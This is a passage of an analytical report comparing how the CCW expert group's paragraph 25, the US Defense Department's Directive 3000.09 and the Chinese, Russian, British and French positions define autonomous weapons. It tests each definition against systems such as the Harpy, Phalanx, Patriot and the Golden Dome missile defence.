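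The convention's title refers to "certain conventional weapons", which strongly suggests that it does not cover nuclear weapons. But the treaty does not define "conventional", and its article on scope lists the kinds of armed conflict it applies to without mentioning kinds of warhead, so the phrase in the draft would not clearly exclude anything. The wording of paragraph 25 would fit a nuclear-armed weapon as well as any other.

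States have discussed nuclear command systems outside the CCW, including in the 2025 General Assembly resolution, and the nuclear powers would almost certainly reject any attempt to cover their arsenals through the CCW. Paragraph 25 therefore probably does not apply to nuclear weapons, although its known wording does not explicitly exclude them.

This makes no difference to Trident or Perimeter, which fall outside the description anyway. It would matter for a nuclear weapon that searched for its own target, as Russia's Poseidon torpedo might on arrival. It would also matter for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A cruise missile with a seeker could be an autonomous weapon when armed with high explosive but fall outside the convention when armed with a nuclear warhead, even with the same software.

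### The November 2026 mandate

The week after the group adopted its report, the group's chair presented it to a committee preparing the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records recommendations that the conference endorse the report's set of elements, including paragraph 25, without prejudging whether they would become a treaty, and that it decide by consensus how the group would continue.

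Austria wanted the conference to start negotiations on a new protocol. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and argued that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the issues left open in the final week. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted states to decide for themselves how people should control these weapons.

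Support for a treaty was broad, but not enough under the consensus rule. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That number is more than three-quarters the size of the CCW's membership, though the headline figure does not show how many of the 98 are parties to the CCW. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

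The outcome was a compromise, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The conference did not agree to begin negotiating a protocol, but the expert group will keep drafting a regulatory text until 2028 and is to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Paragraph 25 is the obvious starting point for that work, and under subparagraph (c), Czechia can ask again for an air defence exemption and Brazil for a limit on time.

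## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is an internal order on how the American armed forces, and the civilian officials who oversee them, must develop and use weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive exempts many supervised defensive weapons from an extra review, and it requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match their commander's intentions. These provisions are versions of the two changes that Czechia and Brazil may ask for again in Geneva.

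### The 2023 text and the order to replace it

The second version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023. A Pentagon official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. It was partly meant to clear up confusion. A former official from the office that rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons.

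On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering another update to the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to issue the update and must then review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the experts in Geneva adopted paragraph 25. The 2023 text was still current in August, when Sari cited it, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

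The order worried some in Congress because the same memorandum reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update of the definitions.

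### Three categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the second version of the directive, defines autonomous weapons by their capability. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. The directive sets no minimum time for stepping in, so a crew counts as supervising whether it has two seconds or two minutes to act.

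A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The computer may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile at the end of its flight, as long as the operator controls which targets are selected. An Aegis cruiser whose captain approves each shot is therefore semi-autonomous. "Fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if their crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view.

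The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not qualify. In September 2026, the chair in Geneva recorded almost the same understanding of paragraph 25, including the example of a particular formation.

Both texts therefore rule out the argument that a crew selects its targets by loading a target profile. The directive is wider in another respect, because it treats selecting a target as identifying it for engagement, whereas paragraph 25 lists identifying and selecting as separate requirements.

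The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version, maintained in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the core of the definition was the same. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* disputes this, arguing that the omission matters as autonomous technology develops. Sari's reading mostly answers the objection, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which would exclude one computer supervising another.

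### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities;
- unarmed platforms, including fully autonomous ones;
- unguided munitions;
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example by wire or laser;
- mines;
- unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous systems that are not weapons.

The last exclusion covers early-warning networks and decision-support software, unless they form part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is now wrong and proposes treating the software "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

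The directive excludes mines but does not define them. The Hammerhead, an American mine that attacks submarines with a torpedo, meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon but is apparently exempt because it is called a mine. A drone submarine that carried the same torpedo and waited in the same place would not be exempt.

The directive's list of exemptions does not include nuclear weapons, so the directive applies to them in addition to the separate American promises about nuclear launch. A Trident missile would be semi-autonomous, since people choose the aim point for each warhead.

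### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

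Formal development starts after much of the early work is done. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, stressed that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense (2023) describes as laboratory work, early models and field experiments. The review before fielding is harder to avoid because fielding means any operational use, so the military cannot skip the review by sending a weapon into combat as a prototype.

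At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or request further input. Lawyers conduct a preliminary review.

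At the second stage, the officials require evidence that tests covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and showed that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon must also have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Lawyers then complete their review.

The requirement on time and area resembles what Brazil wanted in Geneva, and as general policy it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. However, the commander's intentions set the limits. A weapon that searches a large stretch of sea for six hours complies if the commander intended it to.

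### Which weapons are exempt

A weapon does not need the senior review if its intended use fits one of four descriptions:

- It is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon.
- It is a supervised weapon for the local defence of a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. It selects only materiel, meaning equipment, and intercepts attacks that are either urgent or large enough to overwhelm a crew.
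- It is a supervised weapon that selects only materiel and defends drones or uncrewed vessels on operations.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The 2023 version of the directive includes "networked defense", in which a launcher located elsewhere protects a base or ship.

The second exemption would not cover the Super aEgis II, the South Korean sentry gun, if an American base used its automatic mode against approaching people. The gun would be defending an installation, and a guard might be watching it, but it would still need the senior review because people are not materiel. The directive is less clear about crewed aircraft. They are equipment in the ordinary sense, but the directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

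An exemption removes only the senior review. The armed forces must still test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and train its operators. Pentagon guidance is also supposed to require a written record each time a weapon is found exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

### Upgrades and waivers

A weapon that has already passed the review needs another review if an upgrade takes it outside what the officials approved. This happens when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approved version. A software update alone can therefore be enough. The directive does not define "substantially", so someone in the Pentagon has to judge whether a retrained model is a new algorithm or the same one with better data.

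An upgrade that makes an ordinary weapon autonomous also requires the review. If the United States bought the SPICE-250 bomb to strike only targets that a pilot chose, the bomb would be semi-autonomous. An update that let it select a different target when it could not find the first would make it autonomous, and none of the exemptions would cover a bomb used to attack.

A new algorithm does not trigger the senior review for weapons that are already exempt. If the Navy replaced the Phalanx's fixed rules with a neural network, the three senior officials would not have to approve the change, because the gun would still be a supervised defence against urgent attacks on a crewed ship. But the Navy would have to test the new software and show that it met the Pentagon's principles for AI, including that staff understand how it works.

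The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the general requirements for testing and human judgement. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgent military need.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. That might mean that no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or that officials had granted waivers. The Pentagon would not discuss its reviews after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming".

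### Patriot, a homing missile and the Harpy

Because the Pentagon does not publish its classifications, the ones in this table rest on the directive's wording alone.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Supervised autonomous, if it can fire without further human action | No, exempt as local defence |
| Missile that locks on after launch, fired at one ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
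| The same missile, intended to hit any ship of a type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy | Autonomous, unsupervised once searching | Yes |

Accounts of Patriot's automatic mode disagree over whether a person must still make the final decision to launch, but the answer hardly affects whether the directive requires a review. Patriot is exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon if a person must make that decision. Otherwise it is a supervised autonomous weapon, and it is still exempt while it defends a base against missiles. Patriot also entered service decades before the directive, which requires a review only when someone proposes to develop, field or modify a weapon.

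The exemption would probably have covered the shot that killed the two Tornado crew members in 2003. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading straight for them, which would be an urgent attack on a staffed installation. The exemption depends on what the defence is meant to intercept, so misidentifying one aircraft does not change whether it applies. The directive also does not define how far "local" defence extends for an interceptor that can reach an airliner at cruising altitude.

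But a commander could not move the battery forward and use its automatic mode to hunt enemy aircraft, because that would no longer be local defence. The directive makes regional commanders responsible for using exempt weapons only as their exemptions allow, unless they obtain specific approval.

This rule also deals with the anti-ship missile that can be fired on either a recent sighting or an old one. Paragraph 25 may treat the two shots differently, but the Pentagon classifies the missile once, by its intended use, and then forbids commanders to use it any other way.

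The Harpy is the easiest to classify as autonomous. Its users choose only types of radar, which the directive does not count as a specific target group, so it cannot be semi-autonomous. No exemption applies, because it attacks rather than defends. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the autonomous category as excluding loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to strike a target someone has already chosen, but a Harpy has no such target.

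The review would not necessarily stop the Pentagon from buying a Harpy. A War on the Rocks article on myths about the policy stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The officials might approve the Harpy if they thought its patrol area and flight time matched what commanders would want, and if tests showed that it reliably recognised hostile radars.

### "Can" and "intended to"

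A homing missile that locks on after launch meets the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It can select and engage a target without further intervention, but its users intend it to engage only the target they chose. The directive lists such missiles as semi-autonomous, so the weapon's intended use overrides its capability when the definitions overlap. The exemption also depends on intent, since a semi-autonomous weapon loses it only if it has a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously.

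The purpose test places some limits on how homing missiles are used. Their crews must rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the selected ones. The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker can detect targets when it switches on.

Suppose the anti-ship missile's basket is a square of 400 square kilometres. Ten minutes after the sighting, the warship must still be inside the square. With one other ship for every 1,000 square kilometres, the chance that the warship is the only ship there is e^−0.4, or 67 per cent. After an hour, the warship could be anywhere in 9,700 square kilometres, so the chance that it is in the square is about 4 per cent, and the chance that it is the only ship there is less than 3 per cent.

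The directive sets no minimum probability. On a literal reading, a crew whose best available procedure gave them a 3 per cent chance would have maximised the probability. A sensible commander would refuse the shot or wait for a new sighting, and the requirement on time and area supports doing so. But the armed forces set the procedures and can change them without modifying the missile.

A pure capability test would avoid this weakness, but it would class many ordinary homing missiles as autonomous. Each new model would then need two reviews by busy Pentagon officials, which the drafters evidently considered a poor use of those officials' time.

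Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that homing missiles should not count as autonomous. Scharre had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, and Horowitz later ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision. Their argument may be right, but it supports a policy that both have been closely involved in.

### The American paper of September 2025

The United States presented its position on homing missiles at the Geneva talks in *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper dated 2 September 2025. The paper argued that missiles that lock on after launch should be excluded because the operator generally "anticipates" what they will find. According to Sari, it also treated autonomous weapons as systems that apply force, which separates them from decision-support software.

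The word "anticipates" sets a weaker requirement for the operator than the directive does. An official could check the procedures required by the directive against the manuals, but could not check an operator's expectation that way, and the expectation may be unreasonable. The word "generally" also leaves unclear what happens when an operator fires without a firm expectation. Neither text limits how long a missile may search.

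Paragraph 25, adopted a year later, requires people to have "determined" the specific target or group. That sounds stricter than requiring them to anticipate it, but Brazil tried to add the time and circumstances of the attack, which shows that other governments doubted the wording was strict enough.

### Is the semi-autonomous category too elastic?

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements in the directive's 2023 text but criticised its changes to definitions and the ambiguity of its key terms. The semi-autonomous category is open to that criticism. Software can find, identify and rank potential targets, leaving the operator only to press a button, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as pressing the button selects the target. The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not require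 that they have enough time to disagree with what the display shows.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has a similar problem, because the glossary does not define it. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define such judgment throughout an engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Such a definition would help with homing missiles, where the important judgment comes before launch.

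Supporters of the directive reply that its categories were never meant to separate legal weapons from illegal ones. Lawfare explains that the policy only identifies weapons that need an extra level of review, and neither bans nor permits any particular type. On this view, the directive is meant to make named officials responsible for the riskier weapons. If someone wrongly classes a missile as semi-autonomous, it skips the extra review but still goes through testing and legal checks.

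Relying on a weapon's intended purpose works well for a policy inside one department, because the Pentagon can check that intention, at least in its own weapons. The deputy secretary can ask to see a missile's design papers, training manuals and test results, and can order changes if they do not match its stated purpose.

The answer is weaker once the United States offers the same ideas to other governments. In March 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain in presenting draft articles to the Geneva group that used the new American definition of an autonomous weapon, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2025 paper then argued for an exclusion much like the directive's treatment of homing missiles. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, finds that the directive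 falls short of the treaty that more than 70 countries wanted, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

In a treaty, classifying a missile as semi-autonomous could exempt it from the rules altogether. Russia and the US Navy could not demand each other's firing procedures to check whether missile crews actually choose each target.

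## Narrower definitions from China, Russia, Britain and France

The Pentagon's directive classes a supervised gun like the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from the senior review. A government can avoid needing an exemption by defining autonomy so narrowly that no weapon in service qualifies. China, Russia, Britain and France have all set a high threshold at some point, though Britain later gave up its definition and France now supports a much wider one. They could do so because states have no agreed definition, as UNODA's *What are LAWS?* explains. It refers readers to a 2023 compilation of the competing versions.

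*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' submissions, includes the usual reasons for a high threshold. Several states wanted to exclude certain automatic air and missile defences, arguing that these systems are defensive, that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy, and that their algorithms are "deterministic, rather than probabilistic".

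The point about algorithms is weaker than it sounds. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but a neural network can do that too once its training ends. Patriot used fixed rules to recognise missiles in 2003, and it still misidentified a descending Tornado jet as one.

### China: five conditions at once

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for the CCW's 2016 review conference, China treated agreement on a definition as the precondition for discussing anything else. It also acknowledged that autonomous weapons were closely related to existing ones.

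On 13 April 2018 China told the Geneva group that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. States could still develop and build them. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms the same day, according to *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the American think tank CNAS.

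China's position paper that year narrowed the subject further. Lawfare lists the five characteristics it gave for a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

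If a weapon needs all five, an ordinary landmine comes closer than a Harpy or a Phalanx:

| Condition | Simple landmine | Harpy | Phalanx, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the task | Yes | Yes, after launch | Arguable, since a sailor watches |
| Nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes, once it is searching | No |
| Attacks regardless of target | Largely | No | No |
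| Learns and expands its abilities | No | No | No |

A weapon that met every condition would learn by itself, ignore all commands to stop, and attack whatever it found. Armed forces have little reason to want one, because it would endanger its owner as well as the enemy. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so banning it would add little. A manufacturer could escape the definition by fitting a receiver for a stop command or by freezing the software before delivery.

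China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five conditions but used them to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it suggested prohibiting. It added a category of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them "at any time". Each country would choose its own measures to regulate these.

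This was a real change, because the 2018 definition did not count a highly autonomous weapon with a stop button as a lethal autonomous weapon, whereas the 2022 scheme at least subjects it to regulation. But a Harpy that nobody can call off fits neither of the scheme's two categories. People cannot suspend it, so it is not acceptable, but it does not learn or attack indiscriminately, so it is not unacceptable either. China also describes the five conditions as a minimum list. If a weapon must meet all of them to be prohibited, every addition would make the prohibited category smaller.

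China's best argument is that autonomy in one step of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so general restrictions could take away lawful defences. That is a good reason not to ban the Phalanx, but it does not justify limiting a ban to weapons that are all three of unstoppable, indiscriminate and capable of learning.

China cites the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning a weapon early. That protocol was also narrow, banning only lasers designed to blind people permanently. But companies had already developed such lasers, so a government that signed the protocol gave up a weapon it could otherwise have bought.

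In August 2026 China warned the Geneva group that too narrow a scope would create loopholes, according to the United Nations transcript, but it also wanted to exclude long-established weapons. It then joined the consensus on paragraph 25, which describes autonomous weapons without requiring that they be unstoppable or able to learn. Because the paragraph is only a description, China can still argue that any prohibition should cover only weapons that meet China's own five conditions.

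### Russia: everything except ordnance

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that is intended to carry out "combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator".

"Ordnance" ordinarily includes missiles, bombs, torpedoes and mines, and would probably include the Harpy too, because it destroys itself when it attacks. Russia's wording therefore excludes loitering weapons, the clearest examples of offensive autonomous weapons already in service, but still covers reusable machines such as an uncrewed combat aircraft or a robot tank.

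Britain once made a similar distinction for a different purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) did not count cruise and ballistic missiles as unmanned aircraft, because it excluded anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not designed for recovery. This distinction makes sense for organising an air force, but whether a machine is recoverable has little to do with who chooses its target.

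Russia's phrase "any involvement of the operator" is harder to interpret. The same submission recommends that an operator continuously monitor an autonomous weapon and be able to end its mission in an emergency. If monitoring counts as involvement, a weapon that followed this recommendation would not meet Russia's definition. If it does not, a combat aircraft with a stop button could meet it even with a fixed model, because the definition does not require learning.

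The second reading fits the text better. Russia writes that the control system of an autonomous weapon should let someone intervene and deactivate it, which assumes that such a weapon can have a stop control. However, Russia would also accept intervention by an "upper-level control system" instead of a human operator, and that system could be another computer.

Russia argues that states should not put existing highly automated systems into a "special" category requiring immediate restrictions and bans. In its view, automation allows these systems to cope with fast-changing combat and distinguish targets accurately. Patriot's interceptions of Iraqi missiles in 2003 support the claim about fast-changing combat, but its attacks on two friendly jets show that automated systems do not always distinguish targets accurately.

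A definition based on types of weapon offers more legal certainty than one based on functions. An inspector could usually tell a reusable aircraft from a missile, but might never learn whether a missile's crew had chosen a particular ship. Russia therefore objected to defining autonomous weapons "through functions only". It also opposed sorting them into "bad" and "good", which is roughly what China's two categories do.

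Russia, though, saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans, so under its position even a weapon that met its definition would face no new rules.

In a 2025 submission, Russia still called the Geneva group the best forum for discussing military AI. In 2026 it accepted the description in paragraph 25, which relies on functions and does not exempt ordnance. The paragraph therefore covers weapons that Russia's own definition leaves out, including the Harpy. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia praised the part about who determines the target as "a very elegant balance".

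### Britain: from a high threshold to no definition

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine publication *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand "higher-level intent". It explained that Britain's policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law depended on this choice of words. Under this definition, Britain could reject autonomous weapons without giving up the Phalanx.

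The threshold made engineering sense, because a machine that works out what its commander wants and how to achieve it raises problems that a gun programmed with a few speed limits does not.

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee called Britain's definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and asked for a new one within eight months. The British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the criticism in *Lords AI committee*. It described the definition's threshold as science fiction and warned that Britain might adopt weapons that fell below it but still lacked acceptable human control over targeting.

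Systems that would meet the 2017 test no longer look so remote. At the August 2026 session, INHR told delegates about AI agents capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision making, interaction, and execution". A commander might order a group of armed drones to keep enemy vehicles off a road until noon and leave their software to work out how. Such software would arguably meet the test, even if its model were fixed. Adding a stop button would not change this, because the doctrine allowed for human oversight. But a government could always deny that the software "understands" anything, and no inspector could settle that argument.

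The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the doctrine and replaced it with a more general one on air power. It did not replace the definition. In December 2023 another Lords committee proposed two definitions:

- A fully autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force after someone has switched it on, with no more input from its operator.
- A partially autonomous weapon has some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement.

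*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) rejected both. The UK government feared that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and called this a threat to British defence interests. It also objected that a definition based on a system's potential could cover weapons that never behave autonomously in practice. A sentry gun whose owner had permanently disabled its automatic mode might be an example.

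That second objection is reasonable, but a definition could address it by stating whether a disabled function counts. The fear of a ban is a less persuasive reason to have no definition, because a wide definition can come with lighter rules for defensive weapons, as in the ICRC's proposal.

The ministry also worried that an "overly narrow definition could become quickly outdated". A member of the Lords quoted this in an April 2024 debate and replied that a future-proof definition was possible (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The worry applies well to Britain's 2017 wording but less well to the committee's, which did not mention any particular technology. A witness had agreed, in a transcript from UK Parliament, that tying a definition to technology would soon make it redundant, and offered a functional definition that covered warships' air defences and even mines.

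Britain now relies on existing law and what it calls "context-appropriate human involvement". People may be involved in designing a weapon, testing it, setting its limits or supervising it. A fast air defence system at sea might therefore have more freedom than a weapon in a city. This approach is more realistic than requiring a person to approve every shot, but it sets no minimum level of human involvement. Britain could approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch if it judged the earlier controls sufficient.

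Christian Enemark, a professor, told the committee that Britain seemed more comfortable with the term "AI-enabled weapons systems", according to a UK Parliament transcript. A policy built on that term would exclude a Phalanx that ran on fixed rules but include the same gun once it used a neural network. The policy would direct attention to new software, but it would not cover a dangerous weapon with simple rules.

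Britain has been more flexible in Geneva than at home. In 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles containing the American definition, and Reaching Critical Will lists it among the eleven sponsors of draft articles in 2025. In 2026 it joined the consensus on paragraph 25, which is based on what a system can do, the approach Britain had criticised two years earlier. Britain can reconcile these positions because none of the texts is binding or serves as an official British definition.

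### France: fully and partially autonomous weapons

France also began with a very high threshold, describing lethal autonomous weapons in 2016 as future systems with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. This description excluded remotely operated weapons, supervised weapons and existing automatic defences.

In 2021 France and Germany proposed dividing autonomous weapons into two categories. States would ban fully autonomous weapons, which would operate outside human control and outside a responsible chain of command. In France's description, such a weapon could set its own objectives, or change its programme or mission without human approval. States would regulate partially autonomous weapons, which could make some decisions about identifying or engaging targets within a framework set by commanders.

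No weapon discussed so far meets the first description. Even a Harpy stays within the patrol area and signal library that its user loaded, and a Phalanx does not generate new missions. A stop button would normally keep a weapon in the partial category because it preserves human supervision. A fixed model would not be enough by itself to keep a weapon there, since software can change its plan while the model stays the same.

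The Lords committee set a much lower threshold for "fully autonomous". A Harpy can identify, select and engage a radar without further intervention, so it would be fully autonomous under the committee's wording but at most partially autonomous under the French scheme. Governments that promise to ban "fully autonomous" weapons may therefore mean very different things.

The French scheme has the advantage of banning only an extreme case while still addressing other weapons. The hardest boundary to draw is between partially autonomous weapons and automatic ones, which France treats separately. A Phalanx running on fixed rules looks automatic, even though it finds and attacks targets by itself. If the Navy gave it a neural network to classify targets, France would have a stronger reason to call it partially autonomous and regulate it. This would bring new AI under the rules, but a manufacturer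 could try to avoid them by describing a complicated system as a fixed sequence of instructions.

France has since supported a wider description. In 2025 it co-sponsored a paper on the "human element" with ten other European states, as listed by Reaching Critical Will. In August 2026 it told the Geneva group that paragraph 25 should be broad and technologically neutral, and that prohibitions and restrictions should be left to later paragraphs. It also joined Brazil and 37 other parties in calling the June draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript.

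### A stop button and a fixed model

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft patrols a border for twelve hours. It recognises military vehicles with a neural network that its makers froze before delivery, and it attacks them without human approval. An operator can call it off at any time.

None of the four positions would prohibit this aircraft. China would probably classify it as acceptable, and France would probably classify it as partially autonomous. Russia's definition might cover it, but Russia does not propose a ban. Britain's 2017 doctrine would not have counted it as autonomous unless it worked from a general aim.

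The two safeguards are still useful. Freezing the model lets testers examine the same software that is used in combat, and a stop button gives the operator a chance to correct a mistake. But if one operator supervises 20 of these aircraft, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 30 seconds to consider each target. A frozen model can also misidentify a vehicle unlike any in its training data, and it will repeat the error each time it encounters that kind of vehicle.

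A high threshold makes agreement easier because governments give up little, and it protects defences that save lives. These are good reasons to limit a ban but poor reasons to limit the definition, because a weapon outside the definition would also be exempt from milder rules on how long it may search, where it may operate and whether anyone must supervise it. Norway also argued in Geneva that negotiators would find it easier to narrow a broad definition later than to widen a narrow one.

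China's 2022 paper and the French scheme would both ban only weapons that meet the highest threshold and leave other autonomous weapons open to regulation. China would let each country choose its own measures for the border aircraft, while France has backed a common text with limits that would apply to every state.

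## The cases compared: where advanced AI could escape each definition

The table applies seven definitions to the main weapons discussed so far and to the hypothetical border aircraft, which attacks vehicles by itself but has a frozen model and a stop button. The American column shows whether a weapon counts as autonomous, even if it is exempt from senior review. The French column uses only the "fully autonomous" category, which France would ban.

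| Weapon | ICRC | UN paragraph 25 | US directive, 2023 | China, 2018 | Russia, 2024 | Britain, 2017 | France, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Missile locked on after launch, fired at one ship | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
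| Harpy | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hammerhead mine | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |
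| Early-warning network by itself | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Perimeter | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Border aircraft | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |

The three broad definitions cover the Harpy, the Phalanx and the border aircraft, while the four narrower ones do not clearly cover anything in the table. No definition covers Trident, the warning network or Perimeter, the three systems most closely tied to nuclear war. Replacing fixed rules with a frozen machine-learning model would not change any entry in the table. That should reassure governments that want to keep their air defences, but AI could also be added to an old weapon without changing how it is classified.

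### Golden Dome as a test case

Golden Dome, the American plan to defend the whole country against missiles, combines old and new automation. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told a Senate subcommittee that it would be a "system of systems" costing about $185 billion through 2035 (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026). The programme will first improve and connect existing defences, then add new ones, including interceptors in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* reports planned roles for Patriot and a land-based version of Aegis.

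A new command network is meant to link them. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* quotes Guetlein calling it a "glue layer" on top of the existing command systems. Nine companies were building it in March 2026, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Guetlein did not mention AI in his written testimony that April. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the network, but little is public about what it would do.

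Time is shortest in the boost phase, while a missile's motors are still burning. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) explains that an orbiting interceptor can hit the missile in this phase only if its orbit has brought it close enough. Suppose the motors burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and establish its track, and the interceptor averages 6 kilometres a second. If the decision to fire took no time, the interceptor could reach a missile 810 kilometres away. A 35-second decision would reduce that to 600 kilometres.

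The area an interceptor can reach depends on the square of its range, so each one would cover only 55 per cent as much. The defence would therefore need about 1.8 times as many interceptors in orbit, when the total could already run into the thousands, according to Scoles in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. Giving a person time to think would be very expensive, so the programme has a strong reason to automate the decision.

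### A learned model inside an exempt weapon

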